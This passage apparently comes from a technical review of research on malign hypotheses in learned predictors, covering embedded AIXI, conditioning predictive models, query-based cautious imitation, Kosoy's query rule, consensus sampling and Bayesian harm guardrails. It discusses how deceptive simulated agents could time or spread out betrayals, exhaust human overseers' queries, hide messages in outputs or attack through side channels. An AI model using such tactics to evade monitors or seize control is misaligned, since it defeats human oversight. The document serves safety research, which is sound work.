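Other researchers have tried to fit AIXI into its own world with smaller changes. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare the original AIXI to a video game player who sees the screen and presses buttons but doesn't suspect that the game is simulating them. They study a version that uses one universal prior for its actions and observations together, as if the same laws produced both.

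This version can fail in a trivial environment where each observation repeats the agent's last action. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some uncomputable sequence of actions, the predictor never becomes permanently confident of this rule. The failure depends on the universal prior's probabilities for the next symbol adding up to less than one, which happens because some programs stop producing output. If the predictor rescales these probabilities at every step so that they add up to one, it learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Whether it also learns environments with an element of chance is an open question.

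The failure may never occur in practice, because the proof lets an adversary choose the actions and the agent's own policy might never choose those actions. Wyeth and Hutter also don't estimate how much weight malign hypotheses would have. Their results concern the more basic requirement that a predictor treating itself as part of the world must still be able to learn.

One obstacle to this is that the true world may not be among the agent's hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to agents that are part of their world. AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below, and AIXI's own behaviour can't be approximated this way. It therefore doesn't consider environments that contain another AIXI, and the usual guarantees don't apply there. Wyeth and Hutter favour an older solution that gives the agent and its environment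 access to a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about programs that can use the same oracle. An agent can then have hypotheses about others like itself. A procedure that runs forever can approximate such an oracle, but the agent still needs unlimited computing power.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the agent as a computation that its environment simulates, and measures description length using the environment itself as the reference computer. This gives a natural choice of programming language. However, a predictor doesn't know in advance what kind of world it is in, so it can't simply base its prior on this language.

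### Fixing the camera

A predictor with a narrower task could also avoid simulators. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) defines a predictor's "camera" as the whole process that turns events in the world into its data. For a language model, this includes how people write on the internet and how a company collects and filters the text.

A predictor can model its camera data in two ways. It can predict what a specific physical process will record, or it can consider every possible source of its data and try to infer the real one, as a predictor with the universal prior does. In the second case, the typist's keystrokes might come from a simulated keyboard. In the first, the predictor predicts only what happens at the keyboard on the desk, so simulated copies are irrelevant even if there are a million of them. The same restriction would have helped Matolcsi's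 oracle, which made a correct prediction about a different President from the one its users meant.

This excludes the simulator hypothesis instead of giving it less weight, provided the predictor is right about its camera. Hubinger and colleagues describe the kind of model they would like training to produce, but they offer no formula for such a prior. They hope a network won't use capacity to represent simulations, since it can do well in training without them. But if the network learns a very general method of searching for explanations, that search will include simulations as a side effect.

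Careful questions can't solve the problem, because anything that users ask the predictor to assume could also happen in a simulation. Unlikely assumptions make the problem worse. Suppose the predictor assigns a one-in-a-million probability to being in a simulation, and its users ask what would follow from an event that has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening in the real world. If the simulators would certainly stage that event, the predictor should then assign a simulation a thousand times the probability of the real world. The initial probability of a simulation therefore limits how unlikely an assumption users can safely ask the predictor to make.

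A fixed camera can also be too narrow. If a model takes its camera to be the text collected up to a certain date, it may treat any later text as fiction. Hubinger and colleagues found weak signs of this in an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002. It often judged newspaper articles inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, although it accepted the same articles with earlier dates. The pattern was inconsistent, since the model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept it with the date 2100.

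They also considered a predictor that thinks about simulations but refuses to be influenced by them, as someone might refuse to give in to blackmail. This would probably require an agent, which is what they were trying to avoid. They concluded that people could be confident about a model's camera only with tools for examining how the model works inside.

### Learning the prior from people

Christiano thinks these problems stem from a more general flaw, which is that a trained network, like the universal prior, starts from assumptions that don't match what people believe. An agent inside a hypothesis can reason its way to better assumptions and outperform the system that contains it. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains and criticises his proposal to give the system a more human prior from the start.

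Suppose a system has a set of questions with known answers, *D*, and has to answer new questions of a different kind. Ordinary training fits a network to *D* and relies on the network's own biases to extend what it learned. In Christiano's scheme, the system instead searches for a background text *z*, which might contain a few pages of facts, trends and rules of thumb. People judge how plausible *z* is, and how likely each known answer *y* to a question *x* would be if *z* were true. The best text is

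$$z^{*}=\arg\max_z\Big[\log P_{\text{human}}(z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P_{\text{human}}(y\mid x,z)\Big]$$

People then use this text to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a network learns to imitate their answers and answers the rest. The sample comes from the same set as the rest, so the network never faces an unfamiliar kind of question. People can't judge every text and every answer, so other networks learn to imitate their judgements in the same way.

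One text might describe the typist as a person with certain habits, and another might describe simulators who will interfere at a crucial moment. Both explain the first million keystrokes equally well. If people consider the second text a billion times less plausible, its prior carries a penalty of about 30 bits relative to the first, however short a program for the simulators' universe is.

This protection depends on people understanding the text they are judging. A few pages are easy to check but can't contain everything a powerful network would learn from the data. Christiano therefore considered a text as large as a library, which people would consult through another model that summarised it or debated its contents. About a year later, he had largely moved away from this idea and thought *z* would have to reflect the structure of the untrustworthy network itself. Geoffrey Irving, another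 alignment researcher, thought *z* would probably end up being a network's parameters. People would then have to judge the plausibility of billions of numbers, which is much the same problem as understanding an ordinary network. Beth Barnes, who had also worked on the idea, said they had no version that seemed likely to work.

The formula also selects a single text, whereas Christiano wanted a full range of possibilities weighted by probability. If the scheme relies on one text, it has the same weakness as a top-hypothesis predictor. The random sample helps keep the network's average error low, but it may not include the one question on which an error would do great harm.

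### Whether every flaw can be exploited

Kosoy and Christiano disagreed about how good a prior has to be. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano described Kosoy's two-part prior as an attempt to write down the right universal prior, and said this approach scared him. The universal prior has other faults besides its location rules. It doesn't account for the importance of decisions or for facts that agents could learn from their own evolution, and it depends on a choice of programming language. He feared that an attacker would exploit whatever the designers missed.

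Kosoy thought most flaws in a prior would be useless to an attacker. Suppose a prior unfairly favours universes in which space is a grid. This makes simulators from grid universes more likely, but because they evolved there, they will tend to share the bias and mostly target other grid universes. They will probably ignore our universe unless it is also a grid, in which case the true hypothesis gets the same unfair advantage. Most biases should therefore change the weights of malign hypotheses and the true one by a similar factor, leaving the malign ratio about the same.

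This argument doesn't apply to flaws that help simulators whatever their physics, such as the prior's penalty for the location rule. It also assumes that agents clever enough to run the attack haven't noticed and corrected their own bias. Kosoy was confident that a "good enough" prior was possible, and compared this to how any two reasonable programming languages give similar weights. But Christiano's limit requires the remaining advantage to be below about 30 bits, and two reasonable languages can easily differ by more. Kosoy agreed that she couldn't yet fully write down the correct prior, and thought that doing so would be most of the work of building a general AI.

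Christiano preferred *epistemic competitiveness*, which requires the predictor to be able to find any improvement to its prior that an agent inside a hypothesis finds. Designers then don't have to list every flaw in advance. For example, if agents simulate only important decisions, a competitive predictor would apply the same anthropic update to the plain explanation.

Cohen asked Christiano why, if a malign hypothesis can outweigh the true one, a second malign hypothesis shouldn't be able to outweigh the first, and so on. Christiano answered that the first one wins by replacing a bad prior with a better one, and that there is no reason for that to happen twice. On this view, the agents would have little to gain if the predictor already had the better prior. But he conceded that different malign hypotheses might do best on sequences of a billion, a trillion and a quadrillion observations.

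Christiano had no algorithm guaranteed to achieve the goal of competitiveness, but Kosoy gave a reason to think that one exists. An agent that deliberately makes a false prediction knows that the prediction is false, and the system running the agent contains this knowledge. A learning process powerful enough to find the agent should therefore also be able to find a program that uses the same knowledge to recognise doubtful predictions.

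Hubinger doubted this because training might find only a short program that thinks up good strategies for some goal and carries them out. The dangerous knowledge would appear only while that program was running, so the training process could not reuse it. Kosoy replied that the training process could then find a similar program with the goal of giving reliable predictions and warnings. Hubinger still expected such a goal to be much harder to specify than an arbitrary one, as in his toy model, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

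## Asking a human when plausible hypotheses disagree

A system can also guard against malign hypotheses without a better prior, by acting on its own only when all its plausible hypotheses agree. When they disagree, it asks a human, which is called a *query*. As long as the true hypothesis counts as plausible, a malign one can't cause a harmful action alone, because its false prediction conflicts with the true one and triggers a query. In the typist example, Habit and Copy agree for a million keystrokes and disagree on the next. The system then waits for the typist to press the key, and Copy loses most of its weight without having launched anything.

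This protects the critical step even though nobody knows in advance which step it is. But people could have to answer a great many queries.

### Learners that must say "I don't know"

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, studied learners that must not guess. At each step, the learner must either give an accurate answer or output "I don't know", in which case it receives the right answer. A single wrong answer makes the whole run a failure. The aim is to limit how often the learner outputs "I don't know".

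The simplest method keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far and answers only if they all agree. Otherwise the learner says "I don't know", and the correct answer then eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner with *N* hypotheses says it at most *N* − 1 times. In one of the paper's examples, a bar has one customer who starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With 20 customers, there are 20 × 19 = 380 possible pairs of fighter and peacemaker, so the owner can learn to predict fights after saying "I don't know" at most 379 times. An owner who always guessed what most of the remaining hypotheses predicted would make at most eight mistakes.

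For some problems the gap is far larger. If the answer is yes only when every condition on an unknown list holds, and the list is drawn from *n* possible conditions, a learner that guesses makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes. A learner that is not allowed to guess can have to say "I don't know" on the order of 2^(*n*/2) times, which is about a million for *n* = 40.

*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies the cases between these extremes. According to *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016), its method makes at most *k* mistakes and answers "I don't know" at most (*k* + 1)·*N*^(1/(*k*+1)) times, where *N* is the number of hypotheses. With a million hypotheses, allowing one mistake reduces the limit on "I don't know" answers from 999,999 to 2,000, and allowing two reduces it to 300. This tradeoff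 is very favorable when all mistakes do similar harm, but a malign hypothesis may be able to do serious harm with only one mistake.

### An imitator that underestimates every action

These methods eliminate a hypothesis after one error, which doesn't work if the person being predicted behaves partly at random. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a system for this case, and Cohen presented it in the post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. It imitates a human demonstrator, and each of its hypotheses assigns probabilities to the demonstrator's next action. At every step, it does the following:

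1. It ranks the hypotheses by their current weights, which it updates only on actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. It keeps a top set. A hypothesis belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the hypotheses ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set assigns to it.
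4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one. The system uses the remainder as its probability of making a query, in which case the demonstrator chooses the action.

The top set never contains more than 1/α hypotheses. A smaller α therefore makes the system more cautious, but it also keeps more hypotheses that can disagree.

At keystroke 1,000,001, with α = 0.01, both Habit and Copy are in the top set:

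| | y | n | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit (true) | 0.90 | 0.10 | |
| Copy | 0.10 | 0.90 | |
| The imitator's own choice | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Total, including the typist's answers | 0.82 | 0.18 | |

The total probability of n is 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.18, since the typist presses n in a tenth of the queries. This is higher than the true 0.10, but it is the same whether Copy has 25% of the weight or 75%. An ordinary mixture predictor would give n a probability of 0.30 in the first case and 0.70 in the second. If the typist would never press n, Habit would give it zero probability, and the imitator would never press it either.

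Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each of about half a million hypotheses specified how often each client wanted features such as a Michelin star, and a client who got the wrong mix of restaurants would quit. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator made about 487 queries on average in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. After 1,000 steps, the hypotheses in the top set still gave one combination of features probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44, so the imitator chose it without querying with probability 0.11, the lowest of these. None of the hypotheses contained an agent that could time its errors, so the experiment tests how fast queries become rare in an easy case.

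### Why the true hypothesis stays in the top set

The method fails if the true hypothesis drops out of the top set. This can happen because a demonstrator who acts partly at random sometimes takes actions that are unlikely under the true hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the true hypothesis has prior weight *w*, the probability that it ever drops out is at most α/*w*.

The proof uses one divided by the true hypothesis's weight. Suppose Habit is true and has 25% of the weight, while Copy has 75%, so this number is 4. The two hypotheses disagree about which key the typist will press next. With probability 0.9 she presses y, Habit's weight rises to 75% and the number falls to 1.33. With probability 0.1 she presses n, Habit's weight falls to 3.6% and the number rises to 28. The average is 0.9 × 1.33 + 0.1 × 28 = 4, the same as before.

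In general, the number's expected value after any query is at most its current value, whatever the other hypotheses predict. It therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game. A gambler who starts with $10 and can't go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $1,000, however long they play. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 0.1 and α is 0.001, the number starts at 10 and must reach 1,000 before the true hypothesis can leave the top set. The chance that this ever happens is also at most 1%.

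Malign hypotheses can't improve these odds, whatever they predict. Evan Hubinger suggested in the comments that they might imitate the true hypothesis perfectly until it had left the top set, then all err together. Cohen answered that if α is low enough, the true hypothesis will probably never leave the top set.

Safety therefore depends on choosing α well below *w*. Koen Holtman, another commenter, gave an example of what can happen when α is too large. Suppose there are 10¹⁰ equally weighted hypotheses and α is 10⁻⁴. The top set then holds only 10,000 of them and almost certainly excludes the true one. If all the others predict the same action at some step, and that action kills the demonstrator, the system takes it without a query. With α = 10⁻¹¹, the top set includes every hypothesis, and the true one disagrees, so the system queries the demonstrator instead. Holtman added that the error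 would never show up in the data, because later queries would go to a dead person and return no action. The system would learn that the demonstrator's policy had always been to do nothing from that moment on.

### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem concerns any event that would be unlikely if the demonstrator acted the whole time. It needs these assumptions:

- The list of hypotheses is finite or countably infinite and includes the demonstrator's true policy, with some positive prior weight *w*.
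- There are finitely many possible actions and observations, and the event concerns a fixed number of steps, *t*.
- The system can ask the demonstrator at any step, and the demonstrator then chooses the action.
- Neither the demonstrator nor the surroundings react to whether the system or the demonstrator chose an earlier action.

The environment can otherwise be arbitrarily complicated and random. Earlier guarantees for imitators assumed that the situation restarts repeatedly, as in a video game. This system gets only one continuous run, in which a mistake can be permanent.

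Let *p* be the probability of the bad event if the demonstrator acts the whole time. Let *q* be the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true hypothesis stays in the top set. Then

$$q\le\frac{t^{2}s}{\left(\ln\frac{t^{2}s}{27p}-3\ln\ln\left(1+\frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}}\qquad\text{with}\qquad s=|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

where |*A*| is the number of possible actions. The total probability of the event is at most *q* + α/*w*, because the true hypothesis might drop out.

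The formula comes from comparing the two probabilities step by step. If θ is the probability of a query at some step, the imitator takes each action at most 1 + θ times as often as the demonstrator would. In the table above, θ is 0.8 and the imitator's 0.18 is exactly 1.8 times the typist's 0.10. These factors multiply over many steps, so the guarantee is useful only if queries become rare. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all future steps is at most *s*, so the probability of a query must shrink towards zero, though queries may continue forever. θ is cubed because the system learns about the demonstrator only when it makes a query.

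These limits are extremely loose. For the travel agent, assuming all the hypotheses start with equal weight, *s* is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the theorem allows a query at every step for about that many steps. The actual run needed about 487 queries. To keep *q* below 1% over the 32,768 steps, the event's probability under the demonstrator must be one divided by a number with about 10²⁰ digits. In practice, the theorem covers only things the demonstrator would never do, and we already know that an action ruled out by the true hypothesis gets probability zero. The authors didn't know whether better bounds were possible. In the comments, Cohen was 75% confident that the dependence on *w* came from his method of proof and not from the system itself.

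### When *N* hypotheses force *N* queries

Christiano replied to the post with a hard case in which the person isn't random. There are *N* hypotheses, one of which is true, and *N* decisions that could each be catastrophic. At every decision, exactly one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. Usually that hypothesis is a bad one and the majority is right. But at one decision it is the true hypothesis, and the other *N* − 1 all recommend the same catastrophic action.

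The hypotheses split the same way at every decision, so the system can't tell which decision is dangerous and has to ask at all of them. Cohen agreed with this conclusion, though he pointed out that the decisions aren't perfectly alike, since each query eliminates a bad hypothesis. If the hypotheses have equal weights, the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/*w*. The theorem's bound on that number grows faster, at least with the fourth power of 1/*w*, because α must be smaller than *w*.

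Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, found a similar limit for agents that can ask a mentor. In general, any method either keeps asking constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, the agent can avoid catastrophe while asking more and more rarely.

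The dependence on 1/*w* would by itself make the method unworkable, because *w* is likely to be tiny. Cohen and colleagues suggest raising *w* by letting the demonstrator choose the first actions without interruption. This should quickly eliminate ordinary wrong hypotheses, but not malign ones that deliberately predict correctly.

### Kosoy's rule

Kosoy then sketched a rule that needs few queries if malign hypotheses don't greatly outweigh the true one. To keep the argument short, she assumed that there are only two actions, 0 and 1, that every hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty, and that the system would normally follow the weighted majority. She also made four assumptions about safety:

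- The true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, and the designers know δ. They can therefore discard every hypothesis lighter than this.
- Malign hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε, which the designers also know.
- A system that used any selection of the harmless hypotheses would be safe.
- Replacing a safe action with a query never makes it unsafe.

Let *p*₀ be the total prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, and *p*₁ the total for those that predict 1. The system outputs 0 if *p*₀ > *p*₁ + ε or if none of them predicts 1. It outputs 1 in the reverse cases. Otherwise it queries the human and eliminates every hypothesis that was wrong.

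The rule is safe because malign hypotheses can supply at most ε of either total. If *p*₀ leads by more than ε, it would still lead without the malign hypotheses, so the harmless majority supports the same action. If all the survivors agree, the true hypothesis agrees too, because it is one of them.

To count the queries, write *M* for the total surviving weight, *p*₀ + *p*₁. The system asks only when the two sides differ by at most ε, so the smaller side has a weight of at least (*M* − ε)/2. Whichever side turns out to be wrong, at least this much disappears, and at most (*M* + ε)/2 remains. The part of *M* above ε therefore halves with every query:

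$$M_{\text{new}}-\varepsilon\;\le\;\frac{M-\varepsilon}{2}$$

Since *M* starts at no more than 1, it takes about log₂(1/ε) queries to bring it down to around ε. From then on, each query still eliminates at least one hypothesis. Every survivor has a weight of at least δ, so only about ε/δ of them can be left. The number of queries is therefore of the order

$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

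If ε = 2⁻¹⁰ and δ = 2⁻¹⁶, the first part takes about 10 queries and the second about 2⁶ = 64, roughly 74 in total. An exact count, which follows the halving a little further, gives at most 80. A system that asked whenever any two hypotheses disagreed could need 65,535 queries, since up to 65,536 hypotheses can have a weight of 2⁻¹⁶. Under Kosoy's rule, the system can ignore most of these disagreements while harmless hypotheses hold a large majority of the weight.

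Suppose ε is still 2⁻¹⁰ but the malign ratio, ε/δ, is 2¹⁰⁰. The first part still takes about 10 queries, while the second can take 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Someone who answered a billion queries every second would need 40 trillion years. Christiano agreed that the rule settles how many queries are needed when people behave predictably. Whether the method is usable then depends on the malign ratio and on how many separate hypotheses make up the malign weight.

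### How large the ratio is, and when agents would betray the system

Christiano gave a significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Cohen's best guess was still that the true hypothesis is the shorter one, and he said he worked on inner alignment in case he was wrong. Christiano thought this guess was clearly wrong for the largest models, where simple physics gives rise to agents who take over the predictions, and probably wrong for smaller ones, though neither he nor Cohen had a calculation.

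The system needs few queries, even when the ratio is large, if malign hypotheses betray it at the same times, as Cohen expected many of them to do. He said that spreading out the betrayals would be a public good for the malign agents, because it would exhaust the people who answer queries but no single agent would benefit from its own contribution.

Christiano thought each agent would have a selfish reason to spread out. If the system is 99.99% likely to make a query at some crowded moment, any quieter moment offers a better chance. He compared the agents to firms that can sell in more countries than there are firms. The firms wouldn't all crowd into the most attractive countries until nobody made a profit there, because the other countries would then be more profitable.

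Christiano turned this into a worst-case argument. Suppose people are willing to answer a billion queries, and there are two billion competent malign hypotheses. The system can ask about at most half of the two billion best opportunities for betrayal, so at some of them its chance of asking must be at most one half. An agent that betrays the users at one of these gets, on average, at least half of what it could gain from the two-billionth-best opportunity. If the agents' gains are the users' losses, the users should expect to lose at least that much. Christiano noted that the argument wasn't fully formal.

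Cohen replied that the system doesn't have to choose a billion moments in advance, because the agents decide first and a betrayal triggers the query. If the true hypothesis never leaves the top set, an agent can't betray the system without triggering a query. It can settle for small shifts towards actions that the demonstrator might well have taken anyway. Or it can wait, hoping that other agents will betray the system first, until the people get tired of answering and raise α, but Cohen asked which agents would volunteer to go first.

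Christiano and Cohen assume different things about what happens after the billionth query. If the system starts acting on disputed predictions, the malign hypotheses that remain can control it, as Christiano feared. If it keeps asking, they can't control it, but a system that asks all the time may be useless. Cohen said he cared about the share of steps that need a query, not the total number, so a long delay before the next betrayal could still count as success. His reply therefore works only if the operators never relax the rule to save time.

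Hubinger asked why the agents wouldn't coordinate. Cohen answered that they can't communicate, and that any agent that broke the agreement would benefit from the others' restraint as much as those that kept it. If some people wait for the fruit on public trees to ripen and others don't, the impatient ones get the fruit. Another commenter, Ofer, pointed out that agents with partly shared goals might not need an agreement. An agent might rather let a similar agent take control than accept a 0.1% chance of taking control itself and a 99.9% chance that people end the experiment. Cohen thought this was possible but expected few agents to see much value in a world run by some random other agent.

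### People who behave at random

Kosoy's rule eliminates a hypothesis after one wrong prediction, but one answer can't rule out a hypothesis that only gives probabilities for what a partly random person will do. It may take many queries to distinguish a true probability of 0.90 from a malign hypothesis's 0.85. In an example from Li and colleagues, a learner that could observe a coin's probability of heads directly would have to say "I don't know" once. If it sees only the results of tosses, their method needs about 18,400 tosses to estimate the probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

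Kosoy expected that removing her simplifying assumptions would be mostly a technical matter. Christiano guessed that the number of queries would then grow with (ε/δ)², because malign hypotheses can make small shifts in probability. If ε/δ were 64, that would mean about 4,096 queries instead of 64, and if it were 2¹⁰⁰, it would mean 2²⁰⁰. Cohen was a little less sure that the extension would be easy. When predictions are simply right or wrong, errors that die out are finite in number, but probabilities that shrink towards zero can still add up to infinity. For example, if the chance of a query at step *t* is 1/√*t*, there will be about 2,000 queries in the first million steps, and the total will keep growing without limit.

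### Running more than one hypothesis

Christiano expected efficient learning methods to run a single hypothesis most of the time, as a trained network does. Comparing all the plausible hypotheses means running each of them, which could multiply the computation needed for every prediction by the malign ratio. Kosoy replied that an efficient method can probably track several hypotheses at once, because a malign hypothesis is itself an efficient program that somehow models both its own universe and the one it is attacking. Christiano wasn't convinced, because the agents in the malign hypothesis only have to think about a short list of possibilities, whereas the learning system needs a list broad enough to include the true one.

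Engineers could instead compare several trained networks, as Kosoy suggested. Vlad Mikulik, another commenter, shared Hubinger's worry that such networks behave too much alike, and doubted that any would resemble the true hypothesis. He still considered the method safer than using a single network. Cohen agreed with the objection and said he claimed to have solved the problem only for ideal Bayesian reasoning.

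*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) introduces a practical method related to this one for a handful of separately built models. It doesn't require knowing which of them are safe. The system picks one of *k* models at random, generates an output with it, and calculates the probability that each of the *k* models would produce that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest probabilities divided by the average of all *k*. If it rejects the output, it tries again, and after *R* rejections it gives no answer.

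Suppose three models assign probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.1 to an output, and *s* is 2. The average of the two lowest is 0.001 and the average of all three is 0.034, so the system accepts the output only 3% of the time. That low rate is what we want if the third model has hidden a secret message in an innocent-looking picture, since the other models would be unlikely to draw exactly that picture. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any definition of an unsafe output, the system's risk is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. If that average is one in a million and *R* is 10, the risk is at most one in 100,000.

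With *s* = 1, only the lowest probability counts, as in Cohen's imitator, so a single model can prevent the system from ever answering. A larger *s* avoids this, but the designers have to assume that at least *s* models are safe. The safe models also have to produce the same outputs fairly often. If two harmless models phrase their answers differently, the system will rarely accept anything. The method also doesn't help if the same signal triggers misbehavior in every model.

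### When asking or waiting does harm

Kosoy's last safety assumption is that a query can't make safe behaviour unsafe. A self-driving car that stops in the middle of a motorway to ask a question breaks this assumption. Christiano worried that many AI systems people depend on could become uncertain and stop at the same moment. Kosoy answered that people could start with one AI project to research how to organise a world with trillions of robots under this kind of supervision. She expected the project to find a better solution than people could.

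A series of actions can also be harmful even if each action comes from a harmless hypothesis. One hypothesis might predict that an office worker will save a new copy of a file and delete the old one, while another predicts that she will keep the old copy and delete the new one. A system that follows one at one step and the other at the next could delete both copies. Kosoy saw this problem in her own approach and suggested assuming that any dangerous plan takes many bits to describe, even given a description of the demonstrator. Cohen's theorem avoids the problem in principle because the unlikely event can be a whole sequence of actions, though the numerical guarantee is very weak.

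Kosoy pointed out two other gaps. An action by a person and the same action by a machine are physically different events, and an attacker might exploit the difference. This would break the theorem's assumption that nobody reacts to who chose an action. A malign hypothesis might also attack through the physical side effects of running it, such as the machine's use of electricity, rather than through its predictions. Comparing predictions can't detect such an attack. The best solution she knew was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it.

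### Doing more than the human could

A perfect imitator can do roughly what its demonstrator can. The commenter adamShimi argued that if other methods produce AI with superhuman abilities, people will have a strong incentive to abandon imitation. One proposed solution is to imitate a person helped by earlier imitators, and then repeat the process. But adamShimi worried that small departures from human behaviour would build up with each repetition. Cohen thought the guarantees could be chained but would become weaker each time. Kosoy regarded the repetitions as a longer period of imitation, which would require more caution but with limited drawbacks.

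Another option is to let an agent pursue rewards while keeping it close to an imitator of a human. Developers already do something similar when they train a language model with rewards and penalise it for departing too far from an earlier version that only predicts text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* why this may fail if the imitator is an ordinary mixture predictor. For every hypothesis about the human, the mixture contains a variant that predicts the same behaviour until some simple event first happens, and then predicts whatever behaviour earns the most reward. If the variant is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the original's weight, and that ratio stays the same however much data comes in before the event. An agent can wait for the event and then follow the variant for a total penalty of only about 20 bits over its lifetime,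 even if no human would ever have behaved that way.

They also trained an agent with rewards while keeping its behaviour close to that of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model from 2023. The model seldom rules out simple behaviour, and the agent exploited this. The results were bad but not catastrophic. They propose replacing the mixture with Cohen's cautious imitator, because it gives no probability to an action that any hypothesis in its top set rules out. The agent would then have nothing to exploit. But running that imitator would take far too much computation, so they couldn't test the idea.

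Plaut, Zhu and Russell's agent, by contrast, needs its mentor's help only to avoid disasters. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this approach to an agent that also has to earn high rewards where some mistakes are permanent. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning method and asks the mentor when a situation is unfamiliar. Under standard assumptions about learning, and if lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones, both its average shortfall in reward and the share of steps at which it asks go to zero. The agent therefore doesn't need to imitate the human at every step, but it still has to recognise unfamiliar situations, and a malign hypothesis may err in a situation that looks ordinary.

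## Judging danger by the most cautious plausible hypothesis

Plausible hypotheses can disagree about things that don't matter, such as which of two harmless keys the typist will press, so a system can save many queries by considering only disagreements about danger. Before it acts, it estimates the probability of serious harm under the most alarming hypothesis that is still plausible, and it blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) call such a check a guardrail and work out when people can rely on it in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*

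The hypotheses are like a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory of the world, though nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the others may outvote that member. But the committee's highest estimate of harm is always at least as high as that member's.

Suppose an assistant proposes to run a cleanup program on the typist's computer, and harm means that she loses her documents. Three hypotheses fit everything seen so far:

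| Hypothesis | Weight | Chance of harm | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy: the program deletes temporary files | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Buggy: it sometimes deletes a document | 9% | 0.5% | 0.045% |
| Wiper: it usually deletes everything | 1% | 60% | 0.6% |
| **Average over all three** | | **0.735%** | |

With a threshold of 1%, a guardrail that uses the average lets the program run. If Wiper is true, that average is about 80 times too low. A guardrail that uses the highest estimate, a 60% chance of harm, blocks the program.

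### When the highest estimate is a reliable limit

Bengio and colleagues prove one bound for independent data, where each observation is a separate draw from the same fixed distribution. The guardrail finds the hypothesis with the largest product of weight and chance of harm, then uses that hypothesis's chance of harm, which is Wiper's 60% in the table. The bound assumes that the list of hypotheses is finite or countably infinite, that the true one has some prior weight, and that no two predict the same distribution of observations. There is then, with probability 1, a point after which the guardrail never underestimates the true chance of harm.

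This is because the true hypothesis eventually has the highest weight, so another hypothesis can have a larger product only if it predicts more harm. But the theorem gives no bound on how long this takes or on the chance of failure before then. If Wiper were true but had only 0.1% of the weight, its product would be 0.06%, so the guardrail would pick Tidy and report a 0.1% chance of harm.

The paper doesn't discuss malign hypotheses, but these assumptions exclude most of what makes them dangerous. If every observation has the same distribution, a hypothesis can't be accurate until a particular date and wrong afterward. It could still be wrong only about a rare situation, and if that situation comes up once in a billion observations, exposing the error takes about a billion observations.

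The second bound allows each observation to depend on everything that came before. It uses the same top set as Cohen's imitator, where a smaller α lets in hypotheses with less weight. The guardrail takes the highest chance of harm in this set. If the true hypothesis has prior weight *w* and α is less than δ*w*, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$P_{\text{true}}(\text{harm})\;\le\;\max_{i\,\in\,\text{top set}}P_i(\text{harm})$$

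at every step and for every proposed action. The list must again be countable and include the true hypothesis, but different hypotheses may now make identical predictions. With *w* = 10% and α = 0.05%, the chance that the guardrail ever underestimates the harm is about 0.5%. Wiper would be in the top set even with 0.1% of the weight. In practice nobody knows *w*, so nobody can calculate this chance of failure.

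A weaker version of the bound divides the largest product of weight and harm by δ*w*, and doesn't require working out the top set. In the example, that gives 0.006 / 0.0005 = 12, which is useless as an upper limit on a probability.

Neither bound applies if the true hypothesis is missing from the list. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two hypotheses, one favouring heads and the other tails by the same amount. The weights never settle, because each hypothesis has nearly all the weight infinitely often.

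### The exploding slot machine

To test these guardrails, Bengio and colleagues simulated an agent that chooses among the ten arms of a slot machine. Each arm randomly has or lacks each of ten features, and a hidden list determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of listed features it has, and actual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The hypotheses are the 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at first.

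The machine explodes, ending the game, if any single reward exceeds a limit set at roughly the average reward of the best arm. An arm whose average is at the limit therefore causes an explosion half the time, and one whose average is two units lower does so about 2% of the time. The agent prefers arms with high rewards, so it tends to choose the dangerous ones. A game lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm.

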